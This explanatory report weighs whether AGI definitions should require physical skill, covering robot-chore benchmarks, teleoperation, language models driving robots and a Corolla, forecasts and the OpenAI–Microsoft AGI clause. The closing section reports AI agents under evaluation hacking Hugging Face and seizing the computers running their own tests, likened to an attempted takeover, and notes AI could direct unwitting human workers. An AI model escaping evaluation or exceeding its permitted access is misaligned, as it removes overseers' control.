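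Real chores don't follow the formula exactly. A robot that notices it has dropped a sock can pick it up again. If it recovers from half of its mistakes, a 98% success rate per step becomes 99%, which raises the success rate for a 20-step chore from 67% to 82%. Cooking mistakes are harder to correct, because some, such as burning an onion, can't be undone. Failures also tend to cluster. If dim light spoils every grasp in some homes, the average success rate may look acceptable even though the robot almost never works there.

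### Holson's robot olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges for robots, divided into five events (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs), each with a bronze, silver and gold task. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. The robotics company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

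Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots reached gold level in three events: opening a self-closing door and going through it, using a key, and washing a greasy pan. They reached silver level in the other two. The robots completed the tasks in 52% of attempts on average, and their average progress through a task was 72%.

The company needed less than nine hours of new data for most tasks, which is less than half the practice LeCun's teenage driver gets. But like the teenager, the model already had a lot of experience, which came from other robot tasks. A vision-language model without that robot training never completed a task, even after training on the same challenges. The robot still failed about half the time, while most people could learn to use a dog-waste bag in a few minutes.

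The results show little about unfamiliar homes. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock were different, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. Even so, the results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

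### A coffee robot in Edinburgh

University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* (2025) describes a robot that comes closer to the coffee test than any of these household systems, at least in its choice of task. The robot, a single arm with seven joints, is the subject of a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It interprets a verbal instruction and searches the kitchen for a mug, working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes coffee from a jar with water from a kettle, and it adjusts if somebody bumps the mug.

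The robot uses a set ratio of coffee to water, whereas the coffee test requires a robot to make coffee to the householder's taste. The university's announcement also gives no success rate or number of kitchens, so the robot has demonstrated parts of the test without passing it.

### A hundred chores in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests a much wider range of chores, all in simulation. The 2026 edition has 100, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and the organisers supply 200 demonstrations of each. The average demonstration lasts about six minutes, and an entry may take up to 1.5 times as long as people took on the same chore.

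*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that came ninth. It fully completed 27.3% of its attempts, averaged over the chores. It used one trained model for most chores and the language model GPT-6 Astra for some.

The challenge also gives partial credit. Each attempt scores the fraction of goals it met, so a robot that puts away nine plates out of ten gets 0.9. The entry averaged 0.446. This is a fair measure of progress, but a robot that always did 45% of a chore would get about the same score without ever finishing one.

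The same team's 2025 entry won that year's contest. On the 50 chores that appeared in both years, the team's trained model scored 0.371, up from 0.260 in 2025. The team thought its 2025 model had not trained for long enough, so it put most of its effort into training the new one for longer. The ninth-placed score is a useful measure of what a capable independent team could do in November 2026, but eight teams did better.

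BEHAVIOR tests a wider range of chores than Figure's trials in 30 homes, which covered only three. It is a weaker test of novelty, because every entrant could train on demonstrations of every chore. Its simulated plates and cloth also only approximate real ones.

### Gardens

Rivière and Denain put the combined market for robot mowers and cleaning robots at $10 billion and call the robots' abilities narrow. A mower cuts all the grass inside its boundary the same way and doesn't need to know what else is growing. A weeding machine has a harder job because it must tell weeds from crops, but it usually works among one known crop and has only one way of treating a weed. A gardener has to decide what each plant needs, and may leave a self-sown foxglove in one bed but pull one up in another.

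Watering is the gardening task with the most evidence from general-purpose robots, and they have done it badly. The Chinese company MindOn filmed a humanoid watering plants at least about half as fast as a human, but the robot poured somewhat at random, sometimes onto the leaves, and spilled water on the floor. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration of a robot watering new kinds of plants or working in a new place.

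A machine built for one garden can do much better. *Can Machines Garden?* (Adebola, Parikh and colleagues, 2023) compared an automated system called AlphaGarden with professional horticulturalists at the University of California, Berkeley. They tended neighbouring beds of mixed plants with the same arrangement of seeds in two 60-day trials. AlphaGarden did about as well as the horticulturalists at covering the bed and keeping a variety of plants alive, and used up to 44% less water.

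The AlphaGarden comparison was fair and measured results over weeks, as a gardening test should. But AlphaGarden moves its tools on a frame above a bed that its builders laid out. It could not enter an unfamiliar garden and prune the roses, so it is better evidence that software can manage plants than that a robot can garden.

### Home robots on sale

According to Market Business News, 1X sells a humanoid robot for the home, called NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. NEO comes with basic autonomy. If it can't yet do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X expert supervises it remotely.

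*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an assessment by MIT Technology Review that 1X's humanoid NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Rivière and Denain write that 1X's demonstration of NEO watering plants does not appear to have been autonomous. Companies that sell humanoids to consumers have not disclosed how many they have shipped, so order numbers don't show how many households have one doing useful work.

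Judging how much NEO does by itself would require knowing the share of its working time that a person spends controlling it. A remote worker can answer a query from a robotaxi and move on to another car within seconds, but someone steering a robot's hands is occupied for the whole chore.

### Teleoperation as a control experiment

Remote control also lets researchers find out why a robot fails at a chore. If a person can do the chore using the robot's own cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough and the fault is in its control software.

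When a 1X expert controls the NEO robot to complete a chore it could not do alone, its hands are evidently adequate for that chore.

BEHAVIOR allows a broader comparison. People recorded all 20,000 demonstrations by teleoperating the simulated robot, which has two arms with simple grippers, so its body can do all 100 chores. Larchenko and colleagues reduced their model's outputs to the same 21 controls that the human operators used. Their entry fully completed only 27.3% of its attempts, so poor control, rather than the robot's body, probably caused most of its failures. However, the demonstrations don't show how often the operators failed, so it is unclear exactly how far the model was behind them.

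*π0.7* reports a more direct comparison. Its model folded a T-shirt using a robot on which it had no laundry training, and did as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with the same robot. This is close to the unfamiliar-robot test described earlier, except that the model had already learned to fold laundry on other robots.

The robot's body was the obstacle in some of the robot olympics tasks. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot could not turn the sleeve the right way out, and better software would not have helped. The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which Holson's rules did not allow.

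*PAIR* (2026), another simulated household benchmark, tests planning and movement separately by replacing one of them with a perfect substitute. Two robot models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, made less than 10% progress on the tasks even with perfect plans. When the language model Qwen3-VL-8B did the planning and movement was perfect, progress was 34.1%. Movement was the bigger obstacle, but planning was also far from adequate.

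Teleoperation has limits as a control, and they all make the operator look worse than the body allows:

- The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching.
- A delay between the command and the picture makes fast corrections difficult.
- A beginner may fail at a chore that the same person could do after a week of practice.

If an operator can do a chore using the robot, the robot's body is good enough for that chore. Operators can fail even when the body is good enough, so examiners should let several experienced operators try before blaming the hardware.

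### Brooks on hands and touch

Rodney Brooks thinks the hardware of humanoid robots is a serious problem. In March 2025 he predicted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also expected walking humanoids to remain too dangerous for people to be near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems.

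Brooks gave his reasons in a later essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). Human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors in the skin, and people become clumsy when their fingertips are numb. Companies that train robots on video of people at work record how hands move but not what they feel. If Brooks is right, a collection like Index will lack the most important information however large it grows.

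Holson chose tasks such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter partly because he thought at the time that they would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence then did both with robots that have no force sensors. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingers bending and the bread giving way, and the model can judge the force from those images. People had also demonstrated the tasks by operating these robots, so the tasks cannot require touch sensors.

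Sight does not replace touch for every task. When Scientific American asked how a robot could find keys in a pocket, Holson said that nobody knows yet. He considers touch sensors much worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras. Robots that can do a task by sight are often slow. Physical Intelligence's robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold an inside-out T-shirt, according to Rivière and Denain.

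Brooks's prediction could therefore be right even if robots do a lot of housework, because a machine with hands that are "pathetic" by human standards could still empty the dishwasher overnight. He also set no threshold for "pathetic", so people may disagree in 2036 about whether he was right. It would be fairer to time robots and people on the same fiddly jobs, such as threading a needle or doing up buttons.

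His warning about safety has more support from Holson, who notes that a two-legged robot needs sudden bursts of energy to keep its balance and falls over if it loses power. Holson prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base, which would be safer around a frail person like Brooks's imagined Rodney but would struggle with the stairs.

The choice of chore matters more for a test of intelligence than whether Brooks's prediction comes true. Clearing a table mostly tests a robot's software, because people can do it by controlling today's robots, while finding keys at the bottom of a bag still largely tests the robot's fingers.

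## Whether general-purpose AI models can operate machines

GPT-6 Astra excels at mathematics, but it can move physical objects only when connected to a machine. Developers usually connect a general model to a robot or car in one of two ways.

### From an instruction to a movement

In one arrangement, a general model plans and a separate controller moves the robot. If someone says "put the cup in the sink", the system works roughly like this:

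1. The planner finds the cup and the sink in the camera images and breaks the job into steps, such as "pick up the cup" and "go to the sink".
2. It sends a step to the controller, a program or smaller trained model that turns the step into motor commands.
3. It checks the video to see whether the gripper is holding the cup. If the cup has slipped, it sends the step again.
4. It sends the next step, and stops when the cup is in the sink.

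Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a planner of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. It is less good at judging how much of a task is complete. When Google asked it to sort video frames into five stages of completion, it was right 57.4% of the time. It did better at identifying when something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, but was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough to overfill a cup.

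In the other arrangement, developers train the general model further on robot movements, which turns it into a vision-language-action model. It receives the same images and sentence and outputs numbers, such as target angles for the arm's joints over the next second or two, without needing to write a plan first. The robot carries out these movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model outputs the next batch. This repeats until the cup is in the sink. Google DeepMind introduced this arrangement in 2023 in the paper *RT-2: Vision-Language-Action Models Transfer Web Knowledge to Robotic Control*.

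Many robots now combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind vision-language-action model that works with ER 2 and can control a whole humanoid. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin. Humanoids may also need a third layer. In *CLIFT* (2026), the vision-language-action model sets the angles of the arms and hands and the speed and direction of walking. A separate trained controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright.

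Neither arrangement directly shows what a chatbot can do. If a planner's robot gets the cup into the sink, the controller is partly responsible for the success. A vision-language-action model controls the movement itself, but only after developers have changed it.

### What broad training adds

A model that has already learned about cups from text and pictures should need fewer robot recordings to learn to handle one. The driving model EMMA offers some support for this, since it planned slightly better when it started from Gemini. But broad training alone was not enough for any of the tasks in Holson's robot olympics.

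Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports the model's average progress through tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, under different kinds of novelty. The model scored 0.83 in familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the task called for new movements. One would expect this pattern if broad training mostly taught the model about words and appearances. However, Google DeepMind compared the model only with other robot models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of broad training.

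Parada reports that developers can adapt one of the newest models, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that the model is based on Gemma, the company's family of smaller general models. Patel thinks a person also needs a few hours or so to learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot. But the model has already had a great deal of robot training, while most people have never operated a robot.

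### Household errands without an arm

Other researchers have connected unmodified models to machines. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot. The robot had no arm, so the test did not involve grasping. The models could drive a set distance, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. Each model attempted six errands five times each, including finding a delivery, working out which bag probably contained butter, and taking the butter to someone. Three people operated the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

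The people completed 95% of the errands on average, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. The robot's body was therefore good enough, and the failures came from how the models used it:

- **Space.** Models planned routes in a straight line through walls. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better look at a bag, then gave up with the words "I'm lost!"
- **People.** When the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter.
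- **Small movements.** One model went closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and drove the robot over the edge.

Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini ER 1.5, an earlier planner that Google had trained for robots. It scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they concluded that this kind of training did not help. The comparison may be unfair, because ER 1.5 responded about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have been built from it. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

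### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team that could use Claude, the company's AI model, completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Because there were only two teams, some of the difference may have been due to the people in them.

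At the time of the original experiment, Claude could not do the programming tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team, though a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 did four of the tasks in under ten minutes, while the original teams took 361 minutes without Claude and 181 minutes with it.

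It still failed to fetch the ball. Its program moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control. With practice, people using a hand controller could nudge the ball home, because they saw it going off course and adjusted the next push. Neither of the original teams managed to write a program that could do this either, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did. Ilie and colleagues add that none of their tasks tested the lowest level of control, such as working out how to move the dog's legs.

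### A Toyota in a car park

In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gave four general-purpose models control of a real Toyota Corolla. Each model received images from the front of the car and chose a steering direction, steering strength, speed and duration. A conventional program then carried out the command. The 127-metre course was marked by cones in an empty car park, and a safety driver kept a foot over the brake. Each model had up to three attempts in a single conversation, so it could learn from its mistakes.

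| Model | Share of course completed, by attempt | Median time to choose a command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49%, then 100% | 4.9 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 seconds |
| Grok 4.6 | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 seconds |

Astra took 4 minutes 44 seconds to reach the finish, averaging about 0.45 metres per second, or a third of walking pace. Ramabadran and colleagues expect a sixteen-year-old to take well under a minute, though they give no measured times for people.

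Astra probably had little or no training in driving, and it improved in a sensible way. After its first attempt it decided to slow down near bends, and on its second it requested images 33 times instead of 13. Grok also diagnosed its mistakes but could not correct them. It planned to send each command before the previous one ran out, but sent every one too late. Each model had only one conversation, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. Some models refused to drive in earlier trials, which does not show whether they could drive.

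Tests in simulation can include traffic, but they can also make driving easier by pausing until the model responds. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) has vision-language models drive in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with four actions a second. If a model issued commands as slowly as Astra did in the Corolla, about 20 of these actions would be due between one command and the next. A simulated driving score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the simulation pauses for the model.

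Training a language-based model to drive does not ensure that it will follow instructions. *Language2Drive* (2026) gave such models two alternative instructions in matching scenes, because a car that turns left when told to may have been going to turn left anyway. One system, LMDrive, carried out 12% of individual instructions and never carried out both instructions in a pair, though it scored 89 out of 100 for safety.

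### Forty-seven simulated robots

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of unmodified models, with 1,156 tasks on 47 simulated robots. Models work through coding agents, software that lets them write and run programs. Models can choose each movement themselves, write a program to control the robot, or train a controller. Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 of the harder tasks.

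In the standard setting, an agent gets only sensor data and usually can't restart a task, but the simulation pauses while it chooses its next action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the tasks. For 391 of the tasks, there was also a version that gave the agent full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these tasks in that version and 30% in the standard setting. The robots were evidently physically capable of most of these tasks, so weak motors or grippers explain few of the failures.

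To find out what the extra access contributed, the researchers added its main features one at a time.

| What Astra had | Tasks solved, out of 391 |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| All three | 68% |

Restarts helped more than perfect information did, especially with precise work. In one attempt to fit a fan's front guard, Claude Opus 5.5 held the guard more than 36 degrees off the fan's axis, although it had to be within 5 degrees to go on. A real robot can sometimes try again, but not after it has smashed the cup it was handling.

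These percentages understate what the agents can do across the whole exam, because the researchers removed tasks they judged easy or a weaker model had solved. The percentages also depend on the software used to run the model. Astra solved 34% of the standard tests in OpenAI's Codex and 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Mistakes of sight

In the Corolla, the models often misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on, which contributed to 8 of the 11 attempts ending at the first corner. GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that the cones' colours marked the left and right edges.

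Leading models make similar mistakes when no machine is involved. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since the researchers used only questions that at least one model had failed.

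*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in AI models across 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles, the most common kind of error was misperceiving the picture, ahead of faulty reasoning. Such errors can cause more trouble for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot that misjudges a mug's position by a few centimetres may knock it over and then have to deal with the spill.

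### Thinking while the car moves

A model that takes seconds to choose a command cannot correct a skid. Astra typically took 4.9 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 66 metres. Even in the car park, the Corolla had usually moved about 4 metres between the capture of the image Astra was using and the start of Astra's next command.

Claude Fable also had trouble because its commands ran out before it had chosen the next one, so the car stood still. The Corolla's steering took about 4 seconds to respond from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when rolling, which made it harder to turn in time.

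The Embodied First Exam measured the effect of time pressure more directly by running 54 tasks both with and without pauses. Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused and 17 when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5's total fell from 10 to 4, and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 to 5.

Faster chips and smaller models will reduce the delay, but a general model may never need to make every correction itself. Human drivers rely on anti-lock brakes, which release and reapply the brakes faster than any driver could, and people don't conclude from this that drivers lack intelligence. The vision-language-action model in *CLIFT* plans 1.6 seconds ahead and plans again only after the robot has carried out those movements, while the faster controller keeps the robot balanced. It is hard for an examiner to decide how much a fast controller may do before it, rather than the general model, is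 driving the car.

### When the model builds the controller

That problem mostly disappears if the general model writes the controller itself. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Gemini model controls a robot by writing code, without any training on robot actions. The program can run much faster than the model, but it may meet a situation it was not written to handle. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes a tool for a complete motion, runs it, and checks the result before choosing the next step.

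*CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models on writing programs for robots. The models did well when they could combine ready-made commands designed by people, and worse as the researchers removed those commands. The people who design such commands have already solved part of the task, so a program that calls a "pick up the cup" command shows little about whether the model that wrote it could work out how to pick up a cup.

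A simulated football match in the Embodied First Exam is the clearest example of models training a controller. Each agent had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint, so it first had to make them walk. In one version, agents had a graphics processor, a library for trial-and-error training and copies of the match to practise in. Agents trained a controller in most attempts at this version, and four of the 20 attempts won. In the other version, agents wrote the walking movements by hand, and none of the 20 attempts won. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with a trained controller and lost 3–13 with a hand-written one.

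The researchers had given the winners a lot of help, including an example of how to train. The two versions differed in several ways, so it is unclear which part of the help mattered most. In the setting with full simulator access, agents won without a graphics processor, but they all reused the opponent's walking controller.

There is a case for counting this route. Someone who builds a dishwasher that gets plates clean clearly understood the job, even without washing a plate by hand. The "big switch statement" objection also would not apply to a model that could build a working controller for almost any machine, because the model would write the narrow programs as needed instead of choosing among programs that people had made. Chollet's definition fits this case well, since it does not require a system to carry out its new skills in any particular way.

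The route should therefore count, but only for what the model contributes after it first encounters the machine. Examiners should count simulated practice as part of the model's experience, limit the model to tools a human engineer would have, and require it to repair the controller when something unexpected happens. Opus 4.7's program for the robot dog would earn credit for connecting to the sensors and finding the ball, but not for bringing it back.

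### What each side would conclude

Suppose that examiners gave a general model the unfamiliar-robot test and compared it with first-time human operators on many robots and many chores.

| View | If the model succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AGI must include physical work | It has met the physical requirement without a body of its own | It is not AGI, whatever theorems it can prove |
| AGI is thinking alone | It has gained a useful ability that AGI did not require | Nothing changes if the fault lies in movement; a fault in seeing or planning counts against it |
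| Intelligence is efficient learning | This is strong evidence of intelligence, provided it needed little practice | This is evidence against, even if it runs familiar robots well |
| Thinking and physical work need separate labels | It has a good claim to physical AGI | It may still be cognitive AGI |

Most people who care about how much work AI can do would be satisfied with a controller that the model built, since the work gets done, but those who care about learning would first ask how much practice it took.

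Some of the failures in the Corolla count against a model even on a test of thinking alone. Hendrycks and colleagues include vision and speed among their ten areas of cognition, so misreading a line of cones and taking 22 seconds to choose a command are both cognitive failures. The car's wide turning circle, which left little room to correct a late turn, is a physical limit and doesn't count against the model.

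## What the choice of definition changes

Whether the definition of AGI includes physical work has practical effects because people use the term in forecasts, contracts and proposals for safety rules. According to Musser, the term has also steered trillions of dollars in investment.

### Forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two questions about when AGI will arrive, and only the harder one includes a robotics task, assembling a model car. In the second half of 2026, their median forecasts were 38 months apart. The questions also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to robotics alone.

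| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Middle half of forecasts | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Conversation | A Turing test like that of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Two hours with hostile judges, including images and audio |
| Other tests on a computer | School-leavers' mathematics, ambiguous sentences, an old Atari game | A wide-ranging knowledge test, programming problems |
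| Physical task | None | Assembling a model car |
| Who can do all of it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some humans |

The easier question may also stay open for reasons unrelated to ability. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that OpenAI's models had met three of the question's four criteria, leaving only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited three different models, and the question requires a single system. The mathematics test comes from the SAT, and the system must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model that has read much of the web has probably seen more than that, and laboratories have little reason to build one that hasn't.

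A system must meet all four criteria of the harder question, so the forecast date depends on whichever criterion takes longest. If the forecasters are consistent, they give at least a 50% chance that AI will be able to assemble the model car by November 2030. They may think AI will probably be able to do this much sooner but will take longer to pass the Turing test. Metaculus could isolate the effect of requiring robotic assembly by asking the same question without the model car.

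Forecasts also change a lot while the definition stays the same. According to Metaculus, the median forecast for the harder question was June 2033 in October 2025. By the second half of 2026, the median date was 31 months earlier, a shift nearly as large as the gap between the forecasts for the two questions.

Leaving out physical work doesn't always produce an earlier date either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey that defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happens, the median expected year was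 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050.

Forecasters in this survey thus expect an AGI with no physical skills about 20 years later than Metaculus forecasters expect one that can build a model car. One reason is that the survey's AGI must be better than most professionals in *every* desk job, which is a very high standard. Another is that the forecasters are different people, and the survey's panel may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. In the survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4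 hours, with 80% success. Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

Shane Legg's "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people do, is a much lower standard. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of it by 2028 and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder reported that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Raising only the cognitive standard therefore delays his date by about as much as the difference between the forecast dates for Metaculus's questions.

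A forecast is hard to interpret if the forecaster does not restate the definition. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said AGI needed every human cognitive capability, as well as "physical intelligence" of the kind athletes have. He expected it in five to ten years. A few months later he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would come in about 2030, plus or minus a year. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts the two statements and sides with the longer timeline. Hassabis may have become more optimistic, or he may have dropped physical intelligence from his definition.

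Some forecasters now avoid the problem by naming narrower milestones that don't require a robot. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses forecasts from November 2026 for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do all digital tasks.

The choice of definition would matter less if robots soon caught up with AI that does knowledge work. The blog Second Thoughts has suggested that highly capable robots will follow within a few years once AI can handle most knowledge work. The methods behind language models are already improving robot software, AI could speed up the remaining research, and investors would spend heavily once success looked close. When a reader asked how plausible this was, the blog's author admitted it was "handwaving". Even if the research went that fast, factories would need time to build the robots.

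### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" and makes no exception for physical jobs. A system with no body would therefore have to outperform people at a large share of non-physical work, and how large depends on how one measures work.

| What one counts in the United States | Physical share | Share of the remaining work a system with no body would have to do better than people |
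|---|---|---|
| Output, by industry (a reader of Second Thoughts) | More than 25% | More than 67% |
| Paid hours (McKinsey Global Institute) | About 35% | About 77% |
| Wages (Dingel and Neiman) | Up to 54% | Might be impossible |
| Jobs (Dingel and Neiman) | Up to 63% | Might be impossible |

The first figure comes from a blog comment and is only a rough guide. Dingel and Neiman's figures are better supported because they draw on official US surveys of occupations, but they count the jobs people cannot do from home, so they set only an upper limit on the physical share. Counting by industry misclassifies some workers, treating a building firm's accountant as physical and a bank's cleaner as non-physical.

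If AI made legal and accounting work very cheap, that work would make up a smaller share of the economy's value, and plumbing would make up a larger one. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work when it was released might therefore no longer do so ten years later, even if its abilities hadn't declined.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using economic value at all, because it reduces scientific and social questions to money. If economic value is measured by wages, for example, a robot that could care for an elderly parent would be economically valuable where it replaced paid carers but not where it replaced an unpaid daughter.

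### The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For years, a finding of AGI could have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, so the companies needed a more exact test than the phrase in OpenAI's Charter. Willison (2026) traces their attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

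This test has little to do with either side's idea of general intelligence. A system that was good at selling advertising could pass, while a robot that could do any chore would fail if it cost too much for anyone to buy.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models verified as AGI, according to Fortune (2025). But Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

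The companies dropped the AGI clause on 27 April 2026, and none of the terms they have published still depends on a finding of AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company gave up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

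Four months later, Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the old terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, whose members might have had to decide whether AGI must be able to do physical work such as plumbing. His opinion has no effect on the companies' obligations to each other under the new terms.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Andrej Karpathy has complained that people dropped physical work from the definition of AGI. His January 2024 essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, instead treats driverless cars as an early example of how society responds when machines take over a job. If AGI follows the same path, people will see it working in a few places long before it changes most people's lives.

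Waymo's growth fits this pattern. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and in February 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, its cars accounted for less than one mile in 10,000. Karpathy does not consider self-driving finished. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he usually uses the term to mean "self-driving at scale", when people no longer have to get a driver's licence. He expects economic growth to continue at roughly 2% a year with AGI, as it has for the past two and a half centuries.

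Karpathy's argument is about deployment, and it would hold even if the software were generally intelligent. The same program can run in ten cars or ten million, depending on the price of sensors, the number of depots and the speed of regulators. Rodney Brooks instead treated the ability to drive as a requirement for AGI in his 2019 argument. The two arguments are easy to confuse because Waymo has grown slowly for both kinds of reason. Repeatedly driving into closed freeway lanes is evidence about the software's intelligence, unlike a shortage of cars.

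The precedent is less useful for predicting how fast AI will take over desk work. A robotaxi company has to buy and maintain a car for every few passengers, and a mistake can kill someone. A model that drafts contracts needs no vehicle, and a lawyer can correct the draft before anyone signs it. Home robots are more like robotaxis, since each household would need a machine and a falling humanoid could hurt someone.

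### Harm without a body

A safety rule that applies only to AGI will take effect later if the definition requires robotic skill. By then a system with no body may already have done serious harm through computers.

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents did not treat people as obstacles or seek complete control, but they did all this without robots.

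A system can also get physical work done by employing people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes how AI managers have been left to run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such messy work, but a model that can pay someone to carry a box doesn't need a robot arm to move it, and the person may not know what the box is for.

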